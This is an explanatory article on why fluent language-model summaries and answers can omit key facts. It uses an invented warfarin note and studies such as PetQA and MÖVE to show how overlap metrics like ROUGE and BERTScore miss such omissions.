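# Fluency versus Factuality in Language-Model Output: Why Fluent Summaries Omit Key Facts

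## What a fluent but incomplete summary is

An automatic summary is a shorter version of a text written by a computer program. Most summarization systems now use a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and people use the same models to answer questions. The output nearly always reads well. Research on how far readers can trust it has dealt mostly with false statements, but a summary or answer can also fail by leaving out a fact the reader needs, even if everything in it is true. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, describe such answers as factually precise but incomplete, and warn that in sensitive fields a missing fact can do as much harm as a false statement.

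An invented hospital note shows the difference.

- Source: "The patient was discharged on warfarin. He is doing well. He must not take aspirin."
- Reference: "The patient was discharged on warfarin and must not take aspirin."
- Summary A: "The patient was discharged on warfarin and is doing well."
- Summary B: "He went home on warfarin; aspirin is forbidden."
- Summary C: "The patient was discharged on warfarin and must take aspirin."

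The source is the text, record or conversation that a summary or answer must convey. The reference is a summary or answer, usually written by a person, against which researchers score a model's output. Warfarin and aspirin both slow blood clotting, and taking them together can cause serious bleeding, so the last sentence of the note is the most important one for anyone looking after this patient.

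### Fluency, precision and completeness

Fluency is how grammatical, natural and easy to read a text is, whatever its content. Researchers usually judge it sentence by sentence. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, told their judges to look for formatting problems, capitalization errors and obviously ungrammatical sentences, and *OpeNLGauge* (2025) defines fluency as the formal quality of individual sentences. How well the sentences fit together is a separate property, coherence. By these standards, A and C are faultless. B is clipped, and someone who reads it alone may wonder who "he" is, but its grammar is sound. A judge could rate the fluency of all three without seeing the source. Fluency scores don't help distinguish good summaries from bad ones if nearly all of them are fluent. Song, Su and colleagues (2024) leave fluency out of the scoring scheme in *FineSurE* because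 modern models are generally fluent.

Factual precision is the share of an output's statements that are supported. When support is judged against the source, researchers often call it faithfulness, and Fabbri and colleagues call it consistency. Summary A states that the patient left on warfarin and that he is doing well. The source supports both statements, so A scores 2/2, as does B. C scores 1/2 because its second statement reverses the source.

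Completeness, or key-fact recall, is the share of key facts that the output contains. A key fact is one that the output must contain to serve its purpose. For scoring, Song and colleagues write each key fact as a short sentence with a single piece of information and at most two or three entities. Here, the key facts in the reference are the warfarin and the ban on aspirin.

| Summary | Fluency | Factual precision | Completeness |
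|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| B | Terse but grammatical | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| C | Good | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Precision and completeness can differ because they have different denominators. The denominator for precision is the number of statements in the output, so a fact missing from the output cannot lower it. For completeness, it is the number of items on a list that is independent of the output.

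The score also depends on the unit counted. Song and colleagues compute faithfulness as the share of sentences without errors, so summary C, a single sentence containing an error, scores zero. They compute conciseness as the share of sentences that contain at least one key fact. Summary A gets full marks for conciseness because its only sentence contains the warfarin fact, even though that sentence also includes the remark about doing well.

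### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination is a statement in the output that the source or the facts do not support, such as C's instruction to take aspirin. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it as text that is fluent and syntactically correct but inaccurate or unsupported. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which add material that the source lacks. C's aspirin instruction is intrinsic. An added sentence about a check-up on Tuesday, or about aspirin raising the risk of bleeding, would be extrinsic. Either might be true, and many readers would welcome the one about bleeding. Maynez and colleagues found no consensus in their field on whether true additions count as faults, but they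 accepted those that make a better summary.

An omission is a key fact that the source contains or the answer needs, but that the output leaves out. A critical omission is one that could lead to harm or a wrong decision. The missing ban in Summary A is critical because a carer with only that summary might give the patient an aspirin for a headache. Summary C has the same omission because it gives a false instruction in place of the ban, so one error can lower both scores.

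Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that an omission leaves no words in the summary to inspect. A checker can compare the phrase "must take aspirin" in Summary C with the source, but Summary A has no such phrase, so the checker has to start from the source. In *OmitEHR*, a system for hospital records, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) judge separately whether a source sentence belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. Only a sentence that belongs but isn't covered counts as an omission. Summary B lacks the sentence "He is doing well", but it omits none of the key facts on the reference's list.

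Lin and colleagues grade coverage by whether the content of each source sentence is absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. A summary that ended "usual warfarin precautions apply" would probably earn the middle grade for the aspirin sentence. Their system flags only sentences with the lowest grade, so it would probably not flag this one. A pharmacist might find the summary sufficient, but the patient's daughter, who has never heard of warfarin precautions, would learn nothing from it about the aspirin in her bathroom cabinet.

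### Why every summary leaves something out

*Automatic summarising* (Sparck Jones, 1998) defines a summary as "a reductive transformation of source text to summary text", made by selecting what is important or by generalising over it. Both operations lose content, since selection drops whole sentences and generalisation turns "warfarin" into "a blood thinner". Every summary therefore leaves something out, and an omission is an error only when the summary's purpose required the missing fact.

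Sparck Jones, a computer scientist at Cambridge, divided a summary's purpose into the situation in which people will use it, its audience, and its use. A summary may help someone find a document, or it may preview the document, replace it, refresh the memory of someone who has read it, or prompt someone to read it. The doctor who wrote the warfarin note that morning can safely use Summary A as a reminder. For a carer who will never see the note, A replaces it, and the omission is dangerous. For a brother abroad who wants to know how the patient is getting on, the key fact is "doing well", and B is the summary that fails. Even "The note covers the patient's medication and condition" can be a good summary, of the type Sparck Jones called indicative, which names the topics without giving their content. It contains none of the key facts but would work well as an entry in a search index. "It is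 impossible to evaluate summaries properly without knowing what they are for," she wrote, and she dismissed the general-purpose summary as an illusion.

A list of key facts records the summary's purpose, so whoever writes the list partly determines the score in advance. Adding "doing well" to the list for the warfarin note gives A and B the same score, 2/3, although only A leaves out the ban. Counting every fact equally gives a pleasant detail the same weight as a safety instruction, which is why critical omissions need a separate name. *OpeNLGauge* treats the choice of content as more subjective than agreement with the source. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026) requires a highly informative summary to include "all key points, main ideas, and essential facts", which leaves open who decides what is essential. Song and colleagues prefer lists written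 by people who know the field's priorities. For open questions, Dejl and colleagues think it practically impossible to specify a definite set of facts that an answer should contain, so they measure completeness against a chosen collection of texts.

Although what counts as an omission depends on the summary's purpose, it isn't a matter of taste. If a summary will guide the patient's medication, hardly anyone would dispute that it should say the patient must not take a common painkiller.

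Lack of space doesn't always explain an omission. Completeness does compete with brevity, and *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) includes prompts for making a model prioritize one over the other. But Summary A has ten words and Summary B has eight, so A had room for what it left out and used that room for something else.

### Copying and rewording

An extractive summary copies selected sentences from the source, while an abstractive summary puts the content into new words. Many outputs fall between the two, and *FEQA* (2020) describes a range from lightly editing one source sentence to condensing several in new words.

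*Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala, 2026) bases its scores partly on a simple measure of copying, the share of a summary's words that also occur in the source. That share is nine words out of ten for both A and C, the exception being "and", and five out of eight for B. The false summary, C, therefore copies as much as A, which is true but incomplete, and the complete summary, B, copies least. C is false because it drops the word "not" from the wording it copies.

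Copying whole sentences would have prevented that mistake but not A's. A strictly extractive system could return "The patient was discharged on warfarin. He is doing well," which uses only the doctor's words but still omits the ban. Copying protects precision up to a point, but completeness depends on which sentences the system picks.

### Three claims behind the word "trade-off"

When people speak of a trade-off between fluency and factuality, they may mean any of at least three claims, none of which involves fluency in the strict sense. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

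One claim, which *FEQA* calls the "abstractiveness-faithfulness tradeoff", is that rewording raises the risk of error. A system that writes its own sentences can distort the source in ways that a system copying whole sentences cannot. To support the claim, researchers must compare summaries that reword to different degrees and count the unsupported statements. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) adds that a system can look more faithful simply because it copies more, so systems should be compared at the same degree of rewording. Even a firm result would not show whether copied or reworded summaries miss more key facts, because counting unsupported statements does not measure omissions.

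Another claim is that making fewer statements raises precision and lowers completeness. *Factuality on Demand* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between less informative but highly factual answers and more informative answers that may be less accurate. Suppose a model is certain to report the warfarin correctly but has a probability *p* of correctly stating whether the note allows or forbids aspirin. If it writes both statements, it scores 1 on precision and completeness when the aspirin statement is right and 1/2 on each when it is wrong, so each expected score is (1 + *p*)/2. If it stops after "The patient was discharged on warfarin", its precision is 1 and its completeness is 1/2. Stopping early therefore raises expected precision by (1 − *p*)/2 and lowers expected completeness by *p*/2. At *p* = 0.9, precision rises by 0.05 and completeness falls by 0.45.

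The trade-off depends on the model's doubt about a fact. When the source is in front of the model and plainly worded, *p* should be close to 1 and leaving a fact out gains almost nothing; B gets full marks on both scores. The claim applies more strongly when a model must answer from memory. Testing it requires varying how much an answer asserts and tracking both scores. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures the amount asserted as the ratio of claims to reference facts. The amount asserted is a poor substitute for completeness, though. Gong and colleagues define informativeness as the number of separate facts in an answer, correct or not, and by that definition A, B and C each score two.

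Resembling a reference is different from carrying its content. The two are measured separately, and improving one doesn't require giving up the other, but developers who choose or train systems for resemblance can lose content as a result. Overlap metrics automatically score how closely an output resembles a reference. ROUGE and BLEU do this by counting shared words, and BERTScore by comparing word representations. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on examples of the desired output, also encourages resemblance because the model learns to produce text like the examples. Some researchers instead use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, but whether such a judge responds to content or to wording also needs to be tested.

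To find evidence for this gap, researchers must score the same outputs twice, once for similarity to the reference and once for the key facts they contain. In the warfarin example, the two scores rank the summaries differently. Summary C differs from the reference by one word, while Summary B, the only one a carer could safely act on, shares only three words with it ("on", "warfarin" and "aspirin").

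## How overlap metrics score a summary with a missing fact

An overlap metric compares the words in a summary with the words in a reference summary. It does not use a list of key facts, so a missing fact lowers the score only because some of the reference's words are missing too. The size of the drop depends on the formula, the length of the reference and how closely the rest of the summary follows the reference's wording.

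### The formulas

Chin-Yew Lin (2004) designed ROUGE for summaries. Suppose the reference has *m* words, the summary has *n*, and they share *M*, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. For ROUGE-1:

- precision = *M*/*n*
- recall = *M*/*m*
- F1 = 2*M*/(*m* + *n*), the harmonic mean of precision and recall

ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of neighbouring words, so *m* and *n* each fall by one. For ROUGE-L, *M* is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. Lin compares two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" have the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L recall is 3/4 for the first and 2/4 for the second.

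BLEU, a metric from machine translation, calculates the shares of the output's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the reference. It averages these four shares, then lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference. Exact match is 1 if the output and the reference are identical, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise.

Overlap metrics treat different words as unrelated even when they mean the same thing. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", even though the second sentence has the right meaning.

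Their own metric, BERTScore, uses BERT, a language model that turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and its context. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the tokens are, with 1 as the maximum. For a reference of *m* tokens and a summary of *n*:

- recall = (1/*m*) × the sum, over all reference tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any summary token
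- precision = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all summary tokens, of each one's highest cosine with any reference token
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

Researchers call this matching greedy because each token takes its best partner even if another token already has it.

### Scoring the warfarin summaries

The reference, "The patient was discharged on warfarin and must not take aspirin", has 11 words. Summary A has 10 words and shares the reference's first seven, from "the" to "and". Its ROUGE-1 precision is 7/10, its recall is 7/11 and its F1 is 14/21, or 0.67. Summary B has eight words and shares three with the reference, so its F1 is 6/19, or 0.32. All 10 words of Summary C occur in the reference, so its F1 is 20/21, or 0.95.

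| Summary | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-2 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ban missing) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 1/2 |
| B (complete) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 | 2/2 |
| C (ban reversed) | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1/2 |

The complete summary comes last in every column of overlap scores, and the one that tells the patient to take aspirin comes first. Recall alone gives the same order. BLEU multiplies the four shares, so B scores zero because it has no three-word sequence in common with the reference. BLEU's length penalty lowers A's score by about a tenth only because A is one word shorter than the reference. Adding any eleventh word would remove the penalty.

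C ranks where it does partly because all words count equally. It lacks only the word "not", which lowers its score as much as a missing "the" would. Some versions of ROUGE ignore stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "on", but many stopword lists include "not", and with one of those lists C would get a perfect score.

The other reason is that most of the score comes from shared wording. If A ended "and aspirin is forbidden" instead of "and is doing well", it would contain both key facts, but its ROUGE-1 F1 would rise only from 0.67 to 0.76. If it stated the ban in the reference's words, it would score 1. A different reference can reverse the ranking. Against "He went home on warfarin and aspirin is forbidden", which contains the same two facts, B scores 0.94 while A and C both score 0.42. Using several references reduces this dependence on one person's wording, but people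 have to write the additional references.

An omission lowers the score less when the reference is longer. If a reference has 100 words and the ban on aspirin uses four of them, a summary that copies the other 96 has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98. A developer comparing two systems would hardly notice the difference between 0.98 and 1, but a carer who relied on the summary could still give the patient aspirin.

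BERTScore penalizes B's rewording less than ROUGE-1 does, but it also penalizes A's omission less. Greedy matching pairs every reference token with the most similar token in the summary. The closest match for "aspirin" in A is probably "warfarin", another drug, so the missing word still gets partial credit. Suppose for simplicity that A's seven shared words match perfectly and the four missing words have matches with a cosine similarity of 0.6. BERTScore recall is then 0.85, compared with 0.64 for ROUGE-1.

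Zhang and colleagues offer an optional weighting that gives rare tokens more influence. A token's weight is −log(*f*), where *f* is the share of references in the test set that contain it. This would lower A's score more for missing "aspirin". But "not" is a common word, so C's score would drop even less than it does without the weighting.

BERTScores also tend to look high. Zhang and colleagues found that raw scores fall within a narrow range, so they proposed rescaling each score *s* to (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the average score for pairs of unrelated sentences. If *b* were 0.80, a raw score of 0.96 would become 0.80. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how systems rank.

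### Shared topic or shared information

The warfarin example makes ROUGE look better than it is in one respect, because six of A's seven shared words belong to a fact that A and the reference both contain. In *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, Deutsch and Roth (2020) measured how often matched words in real summaries express shared information. They used data from the 2008 and 2009 Text Analysis Conferences (TAC), where systems had summarized sets of about ten documents each. Using the Pyramid Method, experts had marked every unit of meaning in the system summaries and in four references per set. Deutsch and Roth could therefore check whether each pair of matched words came from phrases that expressed the same information.

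On the 2008 data, matches between phrases with the same meaning accounted for an average of only 25% of the ROUGE-1 score and 15% of BERTScore. The ROUGE figure is an upper bound, because when a word had several possible matches, Deutsch and Roth chose the one that made this share largest.

Deutsch and Roth also sorted the matches by grammar. Words that indicate the topic, mostly nouns and noun phrases, accounted for about 70% of ROUGE-1 on the 2008 data, and stopwords for 55%. These categories overlap because the "the" in "the patient" counts in both. Matches that linked a verb to the same subject or object accounted for only 2.2%. This last figure probably understates the shared information because, as they acknowledge, a phrase such as "the Turkish journalist" conveys a fact without a verb. The 25% from the expert annotations is a fairer estimate, though still low.

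Ten other automatic metrics similarly correlated more closely with ROUGE-1 than with the experts' Pyramid scores. The difference in correlation was usually about 0.2.

Still, ROUGE often agrees with human ratings. When Deutsch and Roth compared whole systems on the 2008 data, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings was 0.80, and that of a score based only on shared noun phrases was 0.79. Systems that cover the right topics seem to be rated better overall, so matching topics is enough to rank them fairly well. For individual summaries, the correlations were only 0.49 for ROUGE and 0.45 for noun phrases. These lower figures matter more for omissions because a carer reads one summary and gets no benefit from the system's average.

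*Multi-Review Fusion-in-Context* (2024) suggests that the usual ROUGE F1 score is better at detecting unsupported content than missing content. The paper studies how to merge selected passages from several reviews into one text, and compares ROUGE with human ratings of faithfulness and of coverage, meaning how much of the required content the text includes. ROUGE-1 F1 had a rank correlation of 0.56 with faithfulness but only 0.15 with coverage. Precision had almost no correlation with coverage (−0.05), as expected, because it divides the overlap by the length of the generated text rather than the reference. Recall correlated better with coverage, at 0.35 for ROUGE-1 and 0.38 for ROUGE-L. Researchers who use ROUGE to look for omissions should therefore report recall separately, although even recall is a weak guide.

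### Botanical answers

In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) compared overlap metrics with an expert's judgment of answers about plants. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on 16,962 question-answer pairs from botanical descriptions in French. A biodiversity expert then rated 100 randomly sampled answers to new questions, scoring each from 1 to 5 on five qualities.

The average ratings were high, at 4.74 for accuracy, 4.53 for completeness, 4.48 for both fluency and relevance, and 4.78 for terminology. The average automatic scores were 77 for ROUGE-L and 51 for BLEU, both out of 100, 0.93 for BERTScore, and 0.22 for exact match.

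Fluency ratings correlated weakly with completeness ratings (0.17) and somewhat more strongly with accuracy ratings (0.35). The overlap metrics tracked completeness only a little better than fluency did. The correlation was 0.30 for BERTScore and 0.26 for ROUGE-L, so each metric accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in completeness ratings. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for BERTScore's correlation runs from about 0.11 to 0.47, which is too wide to show that BERTScore is better than ROUGE-L. The interval for the correlation between fluency and completeness includes zero.

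Most of the answers were also good, so their completeness varied little. Correlations are usually lower when most ratings are near the top of the scale. The same metrics might do better on a sample with more bad answers.

Nainia and colleagues give three examples of disagreement between the metrics and the expert:

| Question | Answer | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Expert's completeness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
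| Which organs does the description mention? | Leaves out the peduncle | 80 | 0.96 | 4 |
| What is the base of the leaves like? | Correctly says it is wedge-shaped | 47 | 0.84 | 5 |
| What color are the hairs under the leaflets? | Correctly says white, and adds that they are dense and semi-erect | 22 | 0.80 | 5 |

The peduncle is the stalk that bears the flowers. The answer that omits it scores highest of the three on both metrics because it lists mostly the same organs as the reference. That answer also names the flowers and petals, which appear in the description but not in the reference. The omission and these two correct additions both lowered its score to 80, and the score alone doesn't show which had the larger effect.

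In the other two examples, the metrics undervalue good answers. The second question was only about the base of the leaf, but its reference also describes the tip, so ROUGE-L penalizes the model for omitting the tip. The third answer loses points for giving more detail than its four-word reference.

Nainia and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics fail to penalize critical omissions, but their examples support a more modest conclusion. The answer that left out the peduncle received 4 out of 5 for completeness from the expert and the comment "nearly perfect", so the omission was not critical. In the other two examples, the metrics instead penalized brevity and extra detail. One expert supplied all the ratings, so it is unclear how far another botanist would have agreed. The answers were also short. A missing fact makes up a larger share of the reference's words in a short answer, so metrics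 may miss more in long summaries than they did here.

### Long summaries

F1 scores also fall when a summary is much longer than the reference. If a summary contains every word of the reference but is three times as long, its ROUGE-1 recall is 1 and its precision is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. A summary of the same length as the reference that replaces a third of the reference's words with irrelevant ones gets a higher F1, 0.67, even though it leaves out content that the longer summary includes.

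*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a benchmark for the German public sector, in which 39 models summarized German-language legal and administrative documents. Besides BERTScore, the benchmark used a measure called factual correctness, which resembles scoring by key facts. GPT-4o Mini splits the summary and the reference into separate claims and checks each claim against the other text. The measure then combines the precision and recall of those claims into an F1 score.

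OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B ranked 2nd of the 39 models on factual correctness but 29th on BERTScore. Mistral Large 3 ranked 1st on factual correctness and 16th on BERTScore. Dalerci and colleagues traced the gap to summary length. BERTScore tended to fall as summaries grew longer relative to the reference (a rank correlation of −0.37), while factual correctness had almost no relation to length. Before scoring, GPT-4o Mini condensed long summaries into about as many claims as short ones, which removed the padding.

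The two measures disagreed only on six models, whose summaries were on average more than three times as long as the references. They ranked the other 33 models consistently. *MÖVE* is therefore good evidence that BERTScore can rank a model with accurate content far too low, but it doesn't show that BERTScore favours models that leave facts out. Some of the penalty is deserved, since a summary that long is a bad one for a busy official. Dalerci and colleagues kept both measures in their overall score for this reason, but they left out ROUGE and BLEU, which they considered too dependent on exact wording.

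### Fact-sensitive embeddings

Another approach is to train the similarity measure to respond to facts. Adeola did this in *Focus On Facts* (2026) with a text embedding model, which represents a whole text as a single vector. For each of about 83,000 short texts, Adeola had a language model write a longer version with the same facts and a near-copy with one fact changed. In one near-copy, a "magnesium surface" became a "beryllium surface".

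Before training, the embedding model placed the false near-copy closer to the original than the true rewrite in 99.58% of 8,327 test cases. The warfarin example showed the same pattern, with C scoring above B. The average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the near-copies and 0.83 for the rewrites. Length explains part of the gap, because the rewrites averaged 574 words and the near-copies 116, and the model did worse on longer rewrites. But the model also scored the near-copies higher on average in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least.

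Adeola then trained the model to place the rewrites closer to the originals than the false near-copies. It did so in 29.37% of test cases, up from 0.42%, but still placed the false text closer in about 70%. No human checked the generated texts, so some of the test cases may be faulty.

Training also made the model respond strongly to omissions, whether they were harmful or harmless. Because the rewrites kept every fact, the model learned to treat any missing detail as a difference. Adeola used it to measure how similar each of the 1,600 expert-rated summaries in *SummEval* was to its source. After training, the correlation between similarity and the experts' consistency ratings fell from 0.21 to 0.02. The correlation with their relevance ratings, which measure how well a summary selects the important content, fell from 0.41 to 0.12. The experts gave one summary of an article about Chelsea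 and the footballer Yoshinori Muto full marks for consistency, but its similarity to the article dropped from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out other details.

The model also had trouble with false statements. A summary of an article about Liverpool contained the right names but made false claims about a player and drug use. The summary's similarity score rose from 0.41 to 0.89 after training.

Penalizing every omission is unsuitable when a summary is compared with its full source, since every summary leaves something out. It might work better with a reference that contains only the key facts, where any missing detail would matter. Adeola's summary test compared summaries with sources, so it did not test this possibility.

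### The case for overlap metrics

Overlap metrics remain popular because they cost almost nothing to run, and because ROUGE and BLEU give the same result every time on the same texts with the same settings. LLM judges are less stable. Dalerci and colleagues set GPT-4o Mini to its least random setting and fixed its random seed, but they warn that its scores can still vary slightly. Human ratings are expensive and can be unreliable. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) spent almost £800 on crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions, and only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks.

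The TAC 2008 results also show that the metrics are better at comparing systems than at judging single outputs. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on machine translation and image captioning. On one standard set of German-to-English translations, its F1 correlated with human ratings of whole systems at 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. But translation is easier than summarization in one respect, because a translation should keep everything in the source and the system does not have to choose which facts to include.

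Results on other tasks vary. *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark for Arabic, reports that BERTScore followed human judgments better than ROUGE and BLEU did, which makes sense in a language where one word can take many forms. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, BLEU and ROUGE correlated well with the average grade from human reviewers (0.70 and 0.68, across 45 solutions to legal problems). Legal writing uses fixed terms that are hard to paraphrase, which may help these metrics. However, the grades covered the whole solution, and a metric can predict an overall grade without detecting a particular missing point.

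Schmidtová and colleagues make the strongest case for simple word overlap. They took 120 short hotel highlights written by a language model and had about 20 people judge whether each one contained an error. The share of a highlight's words that also appeared in the hotel's description had a correlation of 0.63 with those judgments, compared with 0.57 for BERTScore and 0.51 for BLEU. Only a recent model trained to judge whether one text follows from another did better, at 0.67, while an older model of the same type reached 0.08. The researchers recommend reporting word overlap when no other measure of faithfulness is available, though they note that negation can easily make it inaccurate.

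They tested for unsupported statements. Each highlight advertises one attractive feature of a hotel, so it doesn't need to cover the rest of the description. For the warfarin note, Summaries A and C have the same share of copied words, and it is higher than the share in B, the only complete summary.

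## How small and fine-tuned models score well with incomplete answers

Fine-tuning can raise a model's overlap scores without adding the facts its answers lack. The model learns the wording of the training examples sooner than their facts, mainly because the same phrases and writing habits recur across examples.

### What the training loss measures

During fine-tuning, the model reads a question and the beginning of the reference answer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A loss function turns the probability of the token that does come next into a penalty. For a reference of *T* tokens, the usual formula is:

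loss = −(1/*T*) × the sum, over all *T* tokens, of log(the token's probability)

Training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the average negative log-probability per token. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to this average, and an unlikely token adds a lot. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a reference has 100 tokens and four of them state the key fact. If the probability of each of those four drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss on each rises by log(10), or 2.3 nats, but the mean loss rises by only 4 × 2.3/100, or about 0.09 nats. Once the model reaches that point in the answer, its chance of writing all four tokens in a row falls from 1 in 16 to 1 in 160,000. Raising the probability of each of the other 96 tokens from 0.50 to 0.55 would nearly cancel the increase in mean loss. A developer who watched only the mean loss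 would see almost no change in a model that had practically stopped stating the key fact.

Facts still affect training. The gradient on a token's logit is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so a token at 0.05 gets almost twice the gradient of a token at 0.5. The four tokens also matter more in a short answer. In a 30-token reference, the same drop would add 0.31 nats to the average loss per token.

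Training examples repeat wording more often than they repeat individual facts. If veterinarians tend to end their answers by recommending an examination, thousands of examples train the model to do the same, while only a handful may mention that a discharge from an unspayed dog can mean an infected womb.

The loss also penalizes correct paraphrases. If the reference continues with "must not take aspirin" and the model gives a higher probability to "should avoid aspirin", the loss rises even though no fact is missing.

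### Imitation and distillation

The example answers can come from another model, as in distillation, which trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student can learn from the teacher's texts or from its probabilities for each next token, which carry more information because they also show which other tokens would have been acceptable. The student takes less compute to run, but its loss is usually still an average over tokens.

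In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a student model gains from training on finished texts. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using 0.3 to 150 million tokens of data. Crowd workers rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, and the quality initially surprised the researchers. Imitation had improved the models' style and instruction following, but it fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. The crowd ratings mostly did not show this difference.

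Those models are now old, and the experiments tested knowledge and problem solving in general rather than omissions. The results are early evidence that models can learn the style of a good answer more easily than the knowledge behind it.

### The PetQA benchmark

The veterinary benchmark *PETQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to compare wording and content in the same answers. It draws on 18,827 questions about dogs and cats, 8,751 of them with an image, from Naver Knowledge iN, a South Korean question-and-answer site. Pet owners wrote the questions, and 23 verified veterinarians wrote the answers. GPT-4o-mini tidied the language and removed uninformative replies, such as bare advice to visit a clinic. The test set has 2,000 text questions and 2,000 questions with images. A veterinary expert who checked 100 question-answer pairs found 99 of the answers relevant but only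 85 correct, so the reference answers are imperfect.

Kim and colleagues asked eighteen models for answers of at most five sentences and scored them with four metrics:

- ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare the wording with the veterinarian's answer.
- For factuality, Gemini 2.5 Flash splits both answers into single facts and checks each fact against the other answer. The score is the F1 of precision and recall, as with factual correctness in *MÖVE*.
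- For helpfulness, GPT-4o rates the answer from 1 to 5 without seeing the veterinarian's.

HCX-SEED-Text, the smallest model, has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, but it is presumably many times larger. On the text questions they scored as follows:

| Model | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Factuality | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, untuned | 0.290 | 0.743 | 0.569 | 4.88 |
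| HCX-SEED-Text, untuned | 0.295 | 0.743 | 0.483 | 3.48 |
| HCX-SEED-Text, fine-tuned | 0.336 | 0.769 | 0.451 | 2.47 |

The untuned small model's answers covered only 53% of the veterinarians' facts, compared with 68% for GPT-4.1. Precision differed much less, at 50% and 54%, so most of the gap in factuality comes from facts the small model failed to convey rather than unsupported statements it added. A developer who looked only at the overlap metrics would miss this gap and have no reason to pay for the larger model.

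HCX-SEED-Text may be a special case because its developer, Naver, also runs the question site, so the model could have learned the site's style before fine-tuning. But Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, tied for the highest BERTScore among the untuned models (0.746), and its helpfulness rating was only 3.75.

Even answers that missed the veterinarian's diagnosis had only slightly lower overlap scores. Kim and colleagues split Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to 694 diagnosis questions into 510 that at least partly matched a condition the veterinarian named and 184 that matched none. The average BERTScore was 0.744 for the matching answers and 0.739 for the others. ROUGE was 0.296 and 0.277, and factuality was 0.607 and 0.571. Helpfulness ratings were also close, at 4.95 and 4.93, although the name of the illness is probably the most important fact in the answer for a worried owner.

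### PetQA after fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the 14 models with publicly available weights on 6,076 text questions and their answers. All 14 scored higher on ROUGE and BERTScore afterward but lower on helpfulness, and 11 scored lower on factuality. Every fine-tuned model now beat every untuned model, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on both ROUGE and BERTScore. On factuality, the best fine-tuned model (0.524) was still behind all four commercial models, the weakest of which scored 0.541.

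The 11 drops in factuality on text questions were small, averaging about 0.025, while ROUGE rose by an average of 0.068. Helpfulness fell by about 1.6 points on the five-point scale, but GPT-4o's helpfulness ratings correlated at only 0.23 with human ratings. The correlation for factuality was higher, at 0.41, but still weak. On questions with images, factuality fell for six of the seven models that can process them, and the losses were often larger. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, dropped from 0.461 to 0.317.

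After Qwen3-VL-32B's factuality on image questions fell from 0.489 to 0.379, Kim and colleagues reviewed 100 of its answers to them. The answers had become shorter, more generic and more cautious. They resembled the reference answers more closely but explained and covered less.

One owner asked about X-rays of a dog that had just had its second seizure. Before fine-tuning, the model commented on the spine, the kneecaps and the raised liver enzymes, said an X-ray could not show the cause of the seizures, and recommended an MRI. After fine-tuning, it wrote three sentences about the limits of X-rays for diagnosing disc problems and the need to hold the dog still. It suggested an MRI only if X-rays proved difficult, and it did not mention the seizures. The veterinarian had advised an MRI regardless. The fine-tuned answer sounds like something a vet might write, so an owner could easily miss the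 omissions.

In one case this review covers, fine-tuning did more damage than usual, but the model's factuality on text questions stayed at 0.513.

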